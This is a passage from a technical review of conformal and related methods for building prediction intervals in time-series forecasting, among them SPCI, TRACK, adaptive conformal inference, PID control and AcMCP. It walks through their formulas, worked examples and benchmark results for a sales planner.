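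The method also assumes that errors, once divided by the scale, have the same shape everywhere. If errors are symmetric on calm days and skewed on volatile ones, even a perfect scale model leaves the wrong share of misses on each side. The scale model should learn from errors on data the forecaster didn't train on. The conformal guarantee, which remains marginal, requires the scale model to be fixed before calibration, so the planner still needs a separate set of errors for calibration.

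### Predicting the next error from recent ones

If volatile days come in spells, recent errors show which kind of day to expect. SPCI, which Xu and Xie introduced in *Sequential Predictive Conformal Inference for Time Series*, uses this information by applying reduction to the errors themselves:

1. Build a table in which each row has several consecutive errors as inputs and the next error as its target.
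2. Train a quantile regression forest on the table.
3. Give the forest the latest errors and obtain quantiles of the next one. For a 90% interval, search all pairs of levels 90 points apart, such as 3% and 93%, for the pair that gives the narrowest interval.
4. Add the two quantiles to the point forecast.
5. When the outcome arrives, add its error to the table, drop the oldest and retrain the forest.

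For longer horizons, SPCI trains a separate forest for each one.

Identifying a calm spell takes several errors. An error of 30 copies almost certainly means the day was volatile, but after an error of 3 there is still a 23% chance that it was. If calm and volatile days alternate at random, past errors contain no information about tomorrow's error, so SPCI can't help.

Xu and Xie prove that SPCI's conditional coverage approaches the nominal level as the number of errors grows. The proof requires the dependence between errors to be stable over time and to fade quickly enough. It also requires the forest to spread its weight over more and more errors and the conditional distribution to be smooth. SPCI has no finite-sample guarantee unless the data are exchangeable and ordinary quantiles replace the forest.

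In tests on wind data, SPCI's 90% intervals covered 95% of outcomes and were less than half as wide as EnbPI's. On simulated series with abrupt changes, SPCI's intervals covered 87%, and reaching 90% coverage required raising the nominal level to 92.5%.

SPCI has done much worse in independent tests. It had the lowest coverage of the eight methods in Sabashvili's monthly sales benchmark. In a simulation in *Conformal Prediction for Multi-Step Forecasting* (He and Yang, 2026), its coverage was only 86%, even though the errors had constant variance and there was nothing to adapt to. This suggests that the cause is noise in the estimated quantiles. Each leaf of the forest may hold few errors, and searching for the narrowest interval favours pairs of quantiles that are too close together by chance.

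### TRACK

He and Yang's own method, TRACK, gives more weight to errors from situations similar to the current one. The planner chooses one or two features that should affect the size of the errors, and a bandwidth that determines how similar a past case must be to count. If the feature is temperature, the bandwidth is 5 degrees and tomorrow's forecast is 30 degrees, an error from a 31-degree day gets a relative weight of 0.96, one from a 34-degree day gets 0.36, and one from a 20-degree day gets zero. The limits of a 90% interval are the forecast plus the weighted 5% and 95% quantiles of the past errors. A variant, TRACK-Abs, uses absolute errors.

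A multi-step version, TRACK-J, builds one prediction set for all horizons. It scores each past path of errors by dividing the squared error at each horizon by the recent average squared error at that horizon, then averaging the ratios. Suppose those recent averages are 100, 125 and 150, and a three-day path has errors of 10, −5 and 20 copies. The ratios are 1, 0.2 and 2.67, so the score is 1.29. The prediction set contains every future path whose score is no larger than the weighted 90% quantile of past scores. This set is an ellipsoid, so the range for one day depends on the values on the other days, and the planner can't read it as a separate interval for each day.

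The theory covers one stationary series whose dependence fades fast enough. The features must have a density that is bounded away from zero over a limited range, and the distribution of the scores must be continuous and change smoothly with those features. The forecaster must use only a rolling window of recent data, or behave almost as if it did. For any group *A*, coverage then differs from the nominal level by at most

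(*c*/P(*A*)) × [*n*^(−ζ/(2ζ + *d*)) + √(*D*/*n*)].

P(*A*) is the group's share of cases, *n* is the number of usable past scores, *d* is the number of features in the weights, and ζ is 1 for a smoothly changing distribution and lower for a rougher one. *D* is the number of time steps each score spans beyond the first. It equals the length *L* of the training window for one-step forecasts and *M* + *L* + 2*H* − 2 for TRACK-J, where *M* is the number of past errors in each average. The result is consistent with the impossibility theorem because the constant *c* depends on the unknown process.

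The first term in brackets is the reason TRACK should use few features. With ζ = 1, halving this term takes 8 times as much data with one feature, 16 times with two and over 16,000 times with twelve. The second term comes from overlap between the scores. A planner with 120 months of data and a 60-month training window has *D* = *n* = 60, so this term equals 1 and the bound probably allows any coverage. He and Yang also prove that no method improves on these rates for every scoring rule with the same span, although some rules are easier to calibrate.

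He and Yang tested TRACK on simulated series of 5,000 observations, using the last 1,000 for testing, and repeated each simulation 100 times. In the process below, the standard deviation of the noise depends on two features and ranges from 0.5 to 3.5. The nominal level is 90%.

| Method | Overall coverage | Both features low | Both features high | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 89.8% | 99.5% | 70.6% | 4.58 |
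| SPCI | 85.7% | 97.5% | 64.8% | 4.08 |
| TRACK | 89.8% | 89.9% | 89.3% | 4.19 |
| TRACK-Abs | 90.1% | 90.1% | 89.6% | 4.20 |

TRACK had the advantage of using exactly the two features that determine the noise. In a harder simulation with a nonlinear trend and volatility that persisted over time, its coverage was 79% at low values of the feature and 84% at high values. Split conformal prediction did worse, with coverage of 73% at low values and 55% at high values.

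They also forecast hourly output at a Texas wind farm and hourly bike rentals in Washington, D.C., one hour ahead. They divided the outcomes into four regions by two features and averaged the distance between each region's coverage and 90%. AgACI, one of the rival methods, combines several rules that adjust the interval's width after each hit or miss.

| Method | Wind: overall coverage | Wind: average regional gap (points) | Bikes: overall coverage | Bikes: average regional gap (points) |
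|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal | 92.3% | 5.0 | 90.3% | 9.3 |
| AgACI | 92.3% | 3.1 | 90.7% | 8.9 |
| SPCI | 74.6% | 21.9 | 73.8% | 12.8 |
| TRACK | 89.4% | 4.3 | 89.3% | 2.0 |
| TRACK-Abs | 90.7% | 0.9 | 89.8% | 1.3 |

TRACK-Abs was clearly the best on this measure, and its intervals were 12% narrower than those of split conformal prediction on both datasets. The signed version's coverage was less even than AgACI's on the wind data, probably because each of its limits depends on a more extreme quantile of only the nearby errors.

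For whole paths of three and ten hours, TRACK-J's joint coverage was between 89.5% and 90.4%. The comparison method, which widens the separate intervals so that all of them should hold at once, covered 91% to 98%. TRACK-J also had smaller regional gaps in all four comparisons. It is weaker when few past cases are similar, because one extreme score can then dominate. As a result, the mean size of its three-step sets in the harder simulation was more than three times the median.

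### Volatility-corrected intervals for pretrained forecasters

A pretrained forecaster already outputs an estimate of its uncertainty, and the planner can correct that estimate instead of starting from raw errors. *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, by Cho and Matteson, makes this correction with a statistical model of volatility. The method isn't conformal and has no distribution-free guarantee.

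At each horizon, the procedure fits a normal distribution to the forecaster's nine quantiles and takes its standard deviation as the stated scale. It then divides each of the last 256 errors by the scale stated at the time. If the forecaster judged its uncertainty correctly, these ratios *e*ₜ would have a variance of 1 at all times. A GARCH model tracks their actual variance *s*ₜ²:

*s*ₜ² = ω + *ae*²ₜ₋₁ + *bs*²ₜ₋₁.

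For a 90% interval, the new lower and upper endpoints are the forecast plus the product of the stated scale, the predicted *s*, and the 5% or 95% quantile, respectively, of a fitted error distribution.

With ω = 0.1, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, the long-run variance is 1. If an error is three times the stated scale, the next variance is 0.1 + 0.2 × 9 + 0.7 × 1 = 2.6, so the next interval is 61% wider than usual. The expected extra variance shrinks by a tenth at each step, so the interval sixteen steps ahead is only 15% wider than usual.

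Cho and Matteson compare the GARCH width with quantile tracking, an online rule that widens the interval by the same amount after every miss, however large the miss. They prove that after a big enough jump in volatility, the GARCH width is closer than quantile tracking's to the correct width at the next step. The result doesn't cover later steps, and it assumes that the first error after the jump is about as large as the new volatility would suggest.

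The table shows how far local coverage is from the nominal level, in percentage points, for TimesFM 2.5's 80% intervals one to four days ahead. Coverage is calculated for every run of 100 consecutive forecasts at a given horizon, and the distance shown is the root mean square over those runs.

| Series (daily) | TimesFM's own | ACI | Quantile tracking | EnbPI | SPCI | Volatility-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
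| Bike rentals | 7.3 | 10.8 | 10.5 | 11.2 | 10.3 | 4.5 |
| Colorado River flow | 9.4 | 19.2 | 18.7 | 22.4 | 18.1 | 6.2 |
| New York electricity demand | 10.3 | 16.1 | 12.6 | 17.1 | 13.6 | 4.8 |
| Nitrogen dioxide in Pasadena | 8.9 | 16.0 | 9.9 | 18.4 | 18.3 | 6.3 |

Even perfect intervals would score about 4 points on this measure, because that is the standard error of coverage over 100 independent outcomes. The corrected intervals come close to this limit. The pattern was similar for Chronos and Moirai. Among the competing conformal methods, quantile tracking mostly has lower error than SPCI in the paper's results, although the text calls SPCI the best.

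TimesFM's own intervals beat all four rival methods on every series. The rivals probably do badly because they work from raw errors and discard the forecaster's predicted scale. The volatility model should therefore be judged by its improvement on the forecaster's own intervals, which is 3 to 6 points in the table. Some of this improvement comes from wider intervals. For electricity, the correction raised overall coverage from 72% to 79% and made the intervals 19% wider. For the river, coverage stayed at 81% and the intervals became 13% narrower, which is better evidence that the correction matches the intervals' width to the conditions.

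The correction's gains shrink at longer horizons, as the sixteen-step example suggests. Nine to sixteen days ahead, it did not improve Chronos's or Moirai's local coverage on the nitrogen dioxide series. On the river series, ACI became competitive for 95% intervals at long horizons.

The procedure also needs a lot of data. It chooses among six versions of the volatility model by comparing their coverage on the last 51 errors, and coverage measured on so few errors has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. Collecting 256 errors from a monthly series would take 21 years.

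### One series or many

The number of forecast errors matters less than how many separate times each condition has occurred. A magazine with ten years of monthly sales may have had two turbulent periods. Even if those periods contain 30 errors, the planner has seen only two examples of how turbulence starts, how bad it gets and how it ends.

A publisher with 1,000 magazines can learn a lot more about conditions that differ between magazines, such as small circulation or a recent price change. Global-CP pools errors across series. Its coverage guarantee is an average over magazines and assumes there are many similar, independent ones. Pooling helps much less with conditions that affect every magazine at once, such as a recession.

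### Evidence that a remedy works

A planner who wants to test one of these methods should choose the groups in advance and include some that the method doesn't use. He and Yang's regions are defined by the same features that determine TRACK's weights, so their results don't show whether coverage is even across other groups, such as weekdays or calm and turbulent weeks. The comparison should use the same point forecasts for every method and include a constant-width interval. It should also report the interval score, because a method can even out coverage by making every interval wider.

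The test needs enough outcomes from the difficult condition. To have an 80% chance of detecting that coverage on volatile days is 80% rather than 90%, the planner needs about 85 independent volatile days, and more if volatile days cluster together. A shop with daily sales could collect them within a year. With monthly data, the planner will usually have to test the method on many similar series, without being able to verify its conditional coverage on any one of them.

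## Updating intervals as new outcomes arrive

If sales become permanently harder to predict, intervals based on past errors will miss too often until enough new errors have accumulated. Online methods react sooner because they adjust the next interval after every outcome. They guarantee average coverage over time, without assuming anything about how the series behaves.

### Adaptive conformal inference

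Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed the simplest online method, adaptive conformal inference (ACI). The planner has a target miss rate α, such as 10%, and a working miss rate α*ₜ*, which sets the quantile of past errors for the next interval. If the working rate is 5.5%, the half-width is the 94.5% quantile of past absolute errors. After each outcome, the planner updates the rate:

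α*ₜ*₊₁ = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

Here err*ₜ* is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is the step size.

With a target miss rate of 0.1 and a step of 0.05, a hit moves the working rate from 0.1 to 0.105, so the next interval is slightly narrower. A miss moves it from 0.1 to 0.055, a second consecutive miss to 0.010, and a third to −0.035. No finite width corresponds to a negative miss rate, so the interval becomes infinite. Infinite intervals can't miss, and each hit adds 0.005, so the rate takes seven more outcomes to return to zero. With monthly sales, that is more than half a year without a usable interval.

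Software that uses the conformal rank rule produces an infinite interval sooner. With fifty past errors, it does so once the working miss rate falls below 1/51, or about 2%, so two misses in a row are enough. A very long run of hits can push the working rate above 1, which gives an empty interval and forces a miss.

### The long-run guarantee

Nine hits together raise the working rate by 0.045 and one miss lowers it by the same amount, so the rate stays level only if about 10% of intervals miss. Gibbs and Candès use this to prove a guarantee in two steps.

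The working rate always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. A single miss lowers it by less than γ, and once it is below zero, the next outcome must be a hit, which raises it. The same argument applies at the upper end.

Adding up the updates for *T* outcomes, of which *M* are misses, gives

α*ₜ*₊₁ = α₁ + γ(α*T* − *M*), with *t* = *T*.

The number of misses beyond the expected α*T* is therefore (α₁ − α*ₜ*₊₁)/γ. Since the working rate stays within its limits,

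|*M*/*T* − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γ*T*).

For 120 months and a step of 0.05, the right-hand side is 16 percentage points, but most of that allowance is for too few misses. Misses can exceed the expected 12 by at most (α₁ + γ)/γ, which is 3, so the planner gets no more than 15 in ten years. With a step of 0.005, the excess can reach 21, and coverage over the same ten years could be as low as 72.5%.

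The guarantee doesn't ensure that the intervals are useful, because a forecaster who mixes infinite and empty intervals can meet it too. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) includes such a method, the "Trivial Predictor", as a baseline. At the 90% level, its coverage is exactly 90% after every ten intervals, which is a better long-run record than ACI guarantees. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) points out that correct long-run coverage doesn't ensure reliable coverage at any individual time.

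A proper score such as pinball loss penalises methods that reach their target coverage by alternating between intervals that are too narrow and too wide. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) analyses one such method, whose half-widths are either zero or the largest possible error. Suppose every absolute error is 20 copies and the largest possible error is 40. Using a half-width of 40 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise gives 90% coverage, but the average pinball loss at the 90% level is 3.6, compared with zero for a constant half-width of 20.

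### Choosing the step size

A large step adapts quickly but makes the interval widths fluctuate. Gibbs and Candès derive an error bound that is smallest when the step is proportional to the square root of how much the ideal working rate changes between outcomes. The planner doesn't know how much that rate changes, so Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 in their experiments.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on the daily volatility of share prices, using forecasts from a model fitted to the previous 1,250 trading days. Over two-year windows, ACI's coverage varied no more than it would if each outcome independently had a 90% chance of falling inside its interval. Intervals with a constant working rate did much worse in some cases, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. Gibbs and Candès chose the four shares in their main comparison from 12 because the constant rate clearly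 failed on them. The comparison is therefore good evidence that ACI can correct such failures, but not that they are common.

*Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani, 2023) tested adaptive conformal inference (ACI) with a step size of 0.1 on Amazon's share price. Coverage stayed very close to 90%, but only because ACI frequently returned infinite intervals.

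Very steady coverage is suspicious. If 90% intervals are exactly right and outcomes are independent, 900 forecasts produce 90 misses on average, with a standard deviation of 9. ACI with a step of 0.05 always keeps the excess to at most 3 misses, so it has to distort correct intervals.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out what this costs. Suppose a method must keep its coverage after *T* outcomes within a constant times *T*^(−β) of the target, on every possible series. They then consider independent data from a distribution that never changes, and add up how far the true coverage at each date is from the target. The smallest total that any method can guarantee grows like

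*T*^max(1/2, β).

Ordinary split conformal prediction has a total of order √*T*, so the requirement does not increase the growth rate as long as β is at most 1/2. ACI with a constant step has β = 1, so the total grows in proportion to *T* and the typical error at each date does not shrink as the planner collects more data.

Letting ACI's steps shrink over time helps, but with β = 1/2 its average error per date falls only like *T*^(−1/4), so halving the error takes 16 times as much data. The best possible rate is *T*^(−1/2), which requires only 4 times as much. Gui and colleagues reach that rate by issuing split conformal intervals and overriding them only when the number of misses is about to leave the permitted range. Their method seems the right default for a planner who doesn't know whether sales will change.

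### Conformal PID control

Angelopoulos and colleagues adjust the interval's half-width instead of the miss rate. Their method is modeled on a PID controller, a standard engineering device that adjusts its output based on the latest error (proportional), the accumulated error (integral) and a prediction of what comes next (derivative).

**Quantile tracking** is the proportional part. The half-width *q* changes after each outcome by

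*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + η(err*ₜ* − α).

With η = 10 copies and a target miss rate of 10%, a hit narrows the half-width *q* by 1 copy and a miss widens it by 9. Each update is a small step in the direction that would have reduced the pinball loss on the latest error. Three misses in a row add 27 copies, whereas ACI with a step of 0.05 would have returned an infinite interval. If absolute errors never exceed *b* and *q* starts at zero, the miss rate after *T* outcomes is within (*b* + η)/(η*T*) of the target. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set η to a tenth of the largest recent error.

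Adaptive conformal inference (ACI) uses the same rule but replaces each error with its rank among past errors. Ranks have a maximum, unlike the errors themselves, so ACI can reach a point where no higher rank is left for widening the interval.

**Error integration** adds a correction based on *x*, the number of misses so far minus the expected number:

*K* tan(*x* log *t* / (*tC*)).

The constants *K* and *C* set the strength of the correction. With *K* = 20 copies and *C* = 0.2, 3 excess misses after 100 outcomes add 17 copies to the half-width, and 6 add 104. At 7 excess misses, the argument of the tangent passes π/2, so the software treats the correction as infinite and the next outcome must be a hit. This gives long-run coverage even if errors have no upper limit. The excess allowed before this happens grows with time, to about 45 misses after 1,000 outcomes, so the correction takes effect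 less often than a constant-step rule would.

Since *x* includes the whole history, old misses can obscure recent ones. In a test on Google's share price, the correction kept coverage stable for most of the series, but coverage began to oscillate towards the end. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest counting only the misses in a recent window.

**Scorecasting** replaces the derivative part. A second model forecasts the next error, or its quantile, and the planner adds the result to the half-width. Scorecasting helps when errors follow a pattern that the main forecaster has missed. In the winter of 2020–21, the official US ensemble forecast of Covid-19 deaths four weeks ahead was repeatedly too low for California. Its 80% intervals missed in 8 weeks out of 10, while PID intervals missed in 3. The scorecaster had learned from the ensemble's errors in other states, which had similar winter waves.

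If the errors are unpredictable, however, forecasting them only adds noise, and the intervals have to widen to cover it. Angelopoulos and colleagues found examples of this when they used a generic scorecaster on share prices. They did get a large improvement on half-hourly electricity demand, but they retrained the base model only once a day, and they caution that such gains are possible only when the base forecaster is imperfect.

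A PID controller has more settings than ACI. In *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) avoid choosing among them by running 343 controllers at once and averaging their half-widths, with more weight on controllers that have narrow intervals and few misses. The table compares this combination with a standard PID controller and with DtACI, a version of ACI that adapts its own step size. The data are normally distributed with variance 1, the forecast is always zero, and the figures are scaled interval scores, where lower is better.

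| Mean of the series | DtACI | Standard PID | Combined PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3.66 | 3.79 | 3.71 |
| Drifts gradually | 5.94 | 5.37 | 5.27 |
| Changes abruptly | 4.80 | 4.60 | 4.51 |

Combining controllers improves on the standard one by only about 2%. The choice between ACI and PID matters more and depends on whether the series changes. With a constant mean, the correct 90% interval is 3.29 wide. DtACI's intervals averaged 3.30 and standard PID's 3.41. After abrupt changes, the combination's worst coverage over 500 outcomes averaged 87.3%, below standard PID's 88.8%.

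### Delayed feedback

These rules assume that the planner learns each outcome before issuing the next interval. A planner forecasting twelve months ahead waits a year for each outcome and issues eleven more intervals in the meantime.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version of ACI in which each outcome sets the working rate for the forecast *h* steps later:

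α*ₜ*₊*ₕ* = α*ₜ* + γ(α − err*ₜ*).

This splits into *h* separate ACI sequences. With monthly data and *h* = 12, each January's result affects only later January forecasts. Each calendar month has its own working rate, which could help in December, but that rate changes only once a year. The guarantee applies to each sequence separately, so it permits 12 times as many excess misses in total. With a step of 0.05, that limit rises from 3 to 36, and coverage over 120 forecasts could be as low as 60%.

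El Halabi and Brandt argue that a delay should be judged only relative to how long old errors stay informative. A ten-day delay is long if errors are related for only three days, but short if they are related for fifty. In their simulations, the ratio of these two times explained interval performance well when the errors were autocorrelated, but less well when only the volatility persisted or the series switched between regimes.

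The alternative is to keep one half-width per horizon and update it every month with the newest outcome. This reacts sooner but can overshoot, because, as *Online Conformal Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) notes, the planner issues several predictions before seeing the effect of an update. Suppose sales shift so that every twelve-month interval misses unless its half-width is widened by 30 copies. With η = 10 copies, each miss adds 9 copies to the half-width and each hit removes 1. The planner sees at least twelve misses before the first widened interval comes due, so the half-width grows by at least 108 copies. Removing the unnecessary 78 takes 78 monthly hits, or six and a half years.

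### The moving-average structure of multi-step errors

Errors of multi-step forecasts are also related to one another. Wang and Hyndman (2026), in *Online conformal inference for multi-step time series forecasting*, start from this relationship. One of their test series follows

*y*ₜ = 0.8*y*ₜ₋₁ − 0.5*y*ₜ₋₂ + *ε*ₜ,

where the shocks *ε* are independent with variance 1. If *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and *ε*₃ are the three shocks after the forecast origin, the errors of the best possible forecasts are:

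- one step ahead: *ε*₁
- two steps ahead: *ε*₂ + 0.8*ε*₁
- three steps ahead: *ε*₃ + 0.8*ε*₂ + 0.14*ε*₁

The three-step error is the latest shock plus a weighted sum of the two before it, a moving average of order 2. In general, *h*-step errors form a moving average of order *h* − 1, which describes the correlation between the errors of overlapping forecasts. In the example, three-step errors from consecutive origins have a correlation of 0.55.

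Wang and Hyndman extend this result to nonlinear series whose behaviour may change over time. The *h*-step error is then

*e*ₕ = *ε*ₕ + *θ*₁*ε*ₕ₋₁ + … + *θ*ₕ₋₁*ε*₁ + *U*ₕ,

where the weights *θ* can depend on the situation at the origin and *U*ₕ is a remainder. The remainder is zero if the series depends linearly on its past. Otherwise its size depends on the curvature of the rule and the squared errors at shorter horizons. For the rule *y*²/10 with a current value of 5, the two-step error is *ε*₂ + 0.5*ε*₁ + 0.1(*ε*₁² − 1). The moving-average part accounts for 1.25 of the total variance of 1.27, so the approximation is very good here. It would be worse with larger shocks.

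The result assumes that the point forecasts are the best possible and that any outside predictors, such as temperature, are known in advance.

### AcMCP

Wang and Hyndman use this structure in autocorrelated multi-step conformal prediction (AcMCP). It is a PID controller for each horizon, with separate upper and lower limits, each aiming for a 5% miss rate. The distance from the point forecast to the upper limit is

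tracked quantile + correction for accumulated misses + predicted error.

The predicted error has the opposite sign for the lower limit, so if the planner expects sales to exceed the forecast by 8 copies, both limits move up by 8.

The predicted error is the average of two forecasts. One comes from a moving-average model of order *h* − 1, fitted to past *h*-step errors. The other comes from a regression of the *h*-step error on the errors at shorter horizons from the same origin. Those shorter-horizon errors aren't known yet, so the planner substitutes their predicted values.

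AcMCP's predicted error may not add much information. At the forecast origin, the latest known *h*-step error is *h* steps older than the one the planner needs, and in an exact moving average of order *h* − 1 the two share no shocks. The best forecast is then the average past error. The regression can't improve on this, because its inputs are also averages of past errors. So when the theory holds exactly, the predicted error is little more than a correction for bias.

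The coverage theorem doesn't depend on the quality of the error forecast. After *n* forecasts at horizon *h*, the miss rate on each side differs from its target by at most

(*c g*(*n*) + *h*)/*n*.

Here *c g*(*n*) is the excess of misses at which the accumulated-error correction forces a hit, and *g* must grow more slowly than *n*. The delay adds *h* because, when the excess reaches that level, the planner can protect the next forecast, but the forecasts already issued can still miss. Either limit of the interval can fail, so total coverage is at least 90% minus twice this bound.

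The delay term shrinks toward zero as outcomes accumulate, but this happens slowly with monthly data. For twelve-month forecasts, the allowance for the delay alone is still 20 percentage points after 120 outcomes. Reducing it to 1 point takes 2,400 outcomes, or 200 years. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound with a similar delay term for quantile tracking, in a setting where data accumulate much faster.

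### Simulation and electricity results

Wang and Hyndman simulated 5,000 values of the series above and forecast it one to three steps ahead. They used 500 observations for training and 500 for calibration. The table shows average widths of 90% intervals from AcMCP and from a multi-step version of ACI whose step size they tuned on the test data. Both methods covered 90% of outcomes. The last column gives the width of the correct interval, calculated from the shocks' variance.

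| Horizon | Tuned ACI | AcMCP | Correct interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.83 | 3.55 | 3.29 |
| 2 | 5.17 | 4.68 | 4.21 |
| 3 | 5.32 | 4.86 | 4.24 |

AcMCP's intervals are narrower than tuned ACI's but 8% to 15% wider than they need to be. Its coverage varies less than it would by chance. Over 500 independent outcomes, the coverage of correct intervals has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points, so swings of two or three points are normal, but AcMCP's one-step coverage stayed between 89.4% and 90.8% in every window of 500. On a series whose behaviour never changes, this steadiness is the distortion that Gui and colleagues describe, and it makes the intervals wider. Wang and Hyndman nevertheless count it in AcMCP's favour.

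Wang and Hyndman also compared AcMCP with multi-step PID, which differs only in using a general-purpose forecasting method to predict the errors. AcMCP had similar coverage and narrower intervals on this series. But its limits mostly overlapped with those of a version that did not forecast errors. Much of the gain over multi-step PID therefore probably came from removing a noisy forecast. On a second, nonlinear series, AcMCP's intervals were generally narrower than multi-step PID's two steps ahead and wider three steps ahead.

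The results on real data are more favourable to AcMCP. Wang and Hyndman forecast daily electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria up to seven days ahead, using data from 2012 to 2014 and a regression on temperature and working days. AcMCP's intervals were narrower on average than multi-step PID's at every horizon, by 19% three days ahead and 22% seven days ahead. They were also narrower than those of the version without an error forecast, with similar coverage. Split conformal prediction, its weighted version and ACI with a step of 0.005 covered too few outcomes in many 100-day windows after September 2014, a problem that AcMCP largely avoided.

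Planners often have to forecast the temperature too. In a separate simulation, Wang and Hyndman replaced a known predictor with a forecast of it. AcMCP kept its coverage near 90%, but its three-step intervals became 8% wider when the predictor varied little and 97% wider when it varied a lot.

### A tuned rival

The default step size of 0.005 may have put ACI at a disadvantage. Wang and Hyndman therefore looked for the smallest step size at which ACI's one-step-ahead coverage was as steady as AcMCP's, and found it to be between 0.035 and 0.065, about ten times the default. They compared the two methods again on electricity demand and on monthly spending in Victoria's cafes and restaurants, forecasting up to twelve months ahead.

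| Forecast | Coverage: tuned ACI | Coverage: AcMCP | Average width: tuned ACI | Average width: AcMCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, 2 days | 90.6% | 90.2% | 37.9 | 30.7 |
| Electricity, 5 days | 91.2% | 94.8% | 64.0 | 55.6 |
| Electricity, 7 days | 90.2% | 89.8% | 50.8 | 47.5 |
| Restaurants, 1 month | 92.2% | 88.9% | 67.5 | 65.5 |
| Restaurants, 7 months | 88.7% | 86.5% | 140.8 | 186.6 |
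| Restaurants, 11 months | 85.7% | 88.7% | 163.9 | 233.8 |

AcMCP's advantage over ACI varies by dataset and horizon. On electricity, AcMCP had the smaller average width at six of the seven horizons, but ACI usually had the smaller median width, because a few very wide intervals raised its average. On restaurant spending, AcMCP's intervals were much wider from six months onwards. Seven months ahead, ACI had both better coverage and narrower intervals. Eleven months ahead, AcMCP's coverage was 3 percentage points higher, but its intervals were 43% wider. The test period of 153 months contains fewer than 14 separate eleven-month periods, so that difference in coverage could easily be due to chance.

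The comparison favours ACI in some ways and disadvantages it in others. Tuning on the test data helps ACI, as does replacing infinite limits with the largest past error, which Wang and Hyndman did for 12% to 89% of the tuned intervals, depending on the dataset and horizon. But steady coverage is a questionable target for tuning, and the large steps it requires caused many of the infinite limits. Interval scores would have allowed a clearer comparison than coverage and width considered separately.

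### Electricity prices in five Australian regions

Wang and Girolimetto tested five methods on Australian electricity prices, using data from April 2026 and the same settings in every region. The table shows the interval scores they report for 90% intervals, averaged over four horizons from 15 to 60 minutes, in Australian dollars per megawatt-hour.

| Region | Split conformal | Weighted | ACI | PID | AcMCP |
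|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New South Wales | 89.1 | 96.6 | 94.7 | 94.5 | 90.2 |
| Queensland | 102.3 | 107.2 | Infinite | 115.1 | 100.2 |
| South Australia | 195.3 | 180.9 | Infinite | 212.3 | 186.1 |
| Tasmania | 53.6 | 53.5 | Infinite | 71.9 | 52.3 |
| Victoria | 72.7 | 75.7 | Infinite | 86.5 | 72.5 |

AcMCP had the narrowest intervals on average in all five regions, 7% to 16% narrower than those of split conformal prediction. Its scores ranged from only 1% worse to 5% better, because penalties for misses offset most of the benefit of narrower intervals. In South Australia, where split conformal prediction covered only 87.5% of prices, giving recent errors more weight worked best.

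Even with a small step of 0.005, ACI issued at least one infinite interval in four regions, which makes its average score infinite. Each limit started with a 5% miss rate and 192 past errors, so about ten misses in a row on one side were enough to make that limit infinite. ACI's typical widths were still similar to those of the other methods.

PID's performance in these results depended heavily on its error forecast. Wang and Girolimetto used a naive forecast, which assumes that the next error will equal the last known one. In New South Wales, PID with this forecast scored best of the five methods 15 minutes ahead (44.8, compared with 58.1 for split conformal prediction) and worst 60 minutes ahead (147.3, compared with 118.2). Errors in the 15-minute forecasts were evidently similar from one quarter-hour to the next, while an error from an hour earlier was a poor predictor. If the last known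 error is unrelated to the next one, subtracting it doubles the error variance and makes the required interval 41% wider.

Updating stored results for four of the methods with an hour of new prices took 0.11 seconds, while rebuilding them from scratch took 39 seconds, so computing time need not be the deciding factor in the choice.

### Correcting bias as well as width

ACI with absolute errors can only widen or narrow an interval around the point forecast. If the forecasts become biased, it has to widen both sides to cover an offset on one. Lade, J. and Kumar (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Adaptive Conformal Inference for Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting*, move the centre too:

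1. At each horizon, keep a running average of signed errors in which the newest error has a weight of 5%.
2. If the average is large compared with the usual spread of errors, add it to the point forecast and subtract it from the stored errors. Otherwise leave both alone.
3. Calculate the interval and update the working miss rate as in ordinary ACI.

The test used a linear regression with 24 lags, trained once and never updated. After the series jumped by 5 units, the model's errors averaged about 4, with a standard deviation of about 1. ACI's intervals had an average width of 8.67, while the corrected intervals averaged 5.50 with the same coverage. Knowing the bias exactly would have allowed a width of 3.43.

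The next table gives the corrected method's interval score divided by ordinary ACI's, averaged over two forecasting models and horizons of 1 to 24 steps. A ratio below 1 means the corrected method scored better.

| Data | Score ratio |
|---|---|
| Simulated, mean and volatility shift | 0.83 |
| Simulated, mean shift | 0.87 |
| Simulated, volatility shift | 1.00 |
| Simulated, no shift | 1.00 |
| Household electricity | 1.06 |
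| Transformer temperature | 1.08 |
| Weather | 1.15 |

All of the simulated gain came from the linear regression. The correction did not help the other model, a random walk, because a random walk adjusts to a new level by itself.

Lade and colleagues describe the real-data results as neutral because none of the differences is statistically significant. However, they had only eight runs per dataset and used a one-sided test for improvement, which can't detect harm. The correction made the score worse on all three real datasets, probably because the running average is noisy. On the weather data, the standard deviation of that average was 0.17 one step ahead and 1.42 twelve steps ahead, because overlapping errors don't average out quickly. They also compared the method only with ACI on absolute errors, although ACI on signed errors already allows for some of the bias. A planner who can retrain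 the model after a change in level should try that first.

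## Intervals for whole paths and totals

Suppose the magazine planner has a well-calibrated 90% interval for each of the next twelve months and is about to sign an annual contract for paper. The planner needs to know how likely every month is to stay inside its interval and how much the year's total could vary. The separate intervals are not enough to determine either. If misses are independent, all twelve intervals hold only 28% of the time. Wolf and Wunderli (2015), in *Bootstrap Joint Prediction Regions*, simulated nine processes and found that twelve separate 90% intervals all held between 30% and 64% of the time.

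### The interval for an annual total

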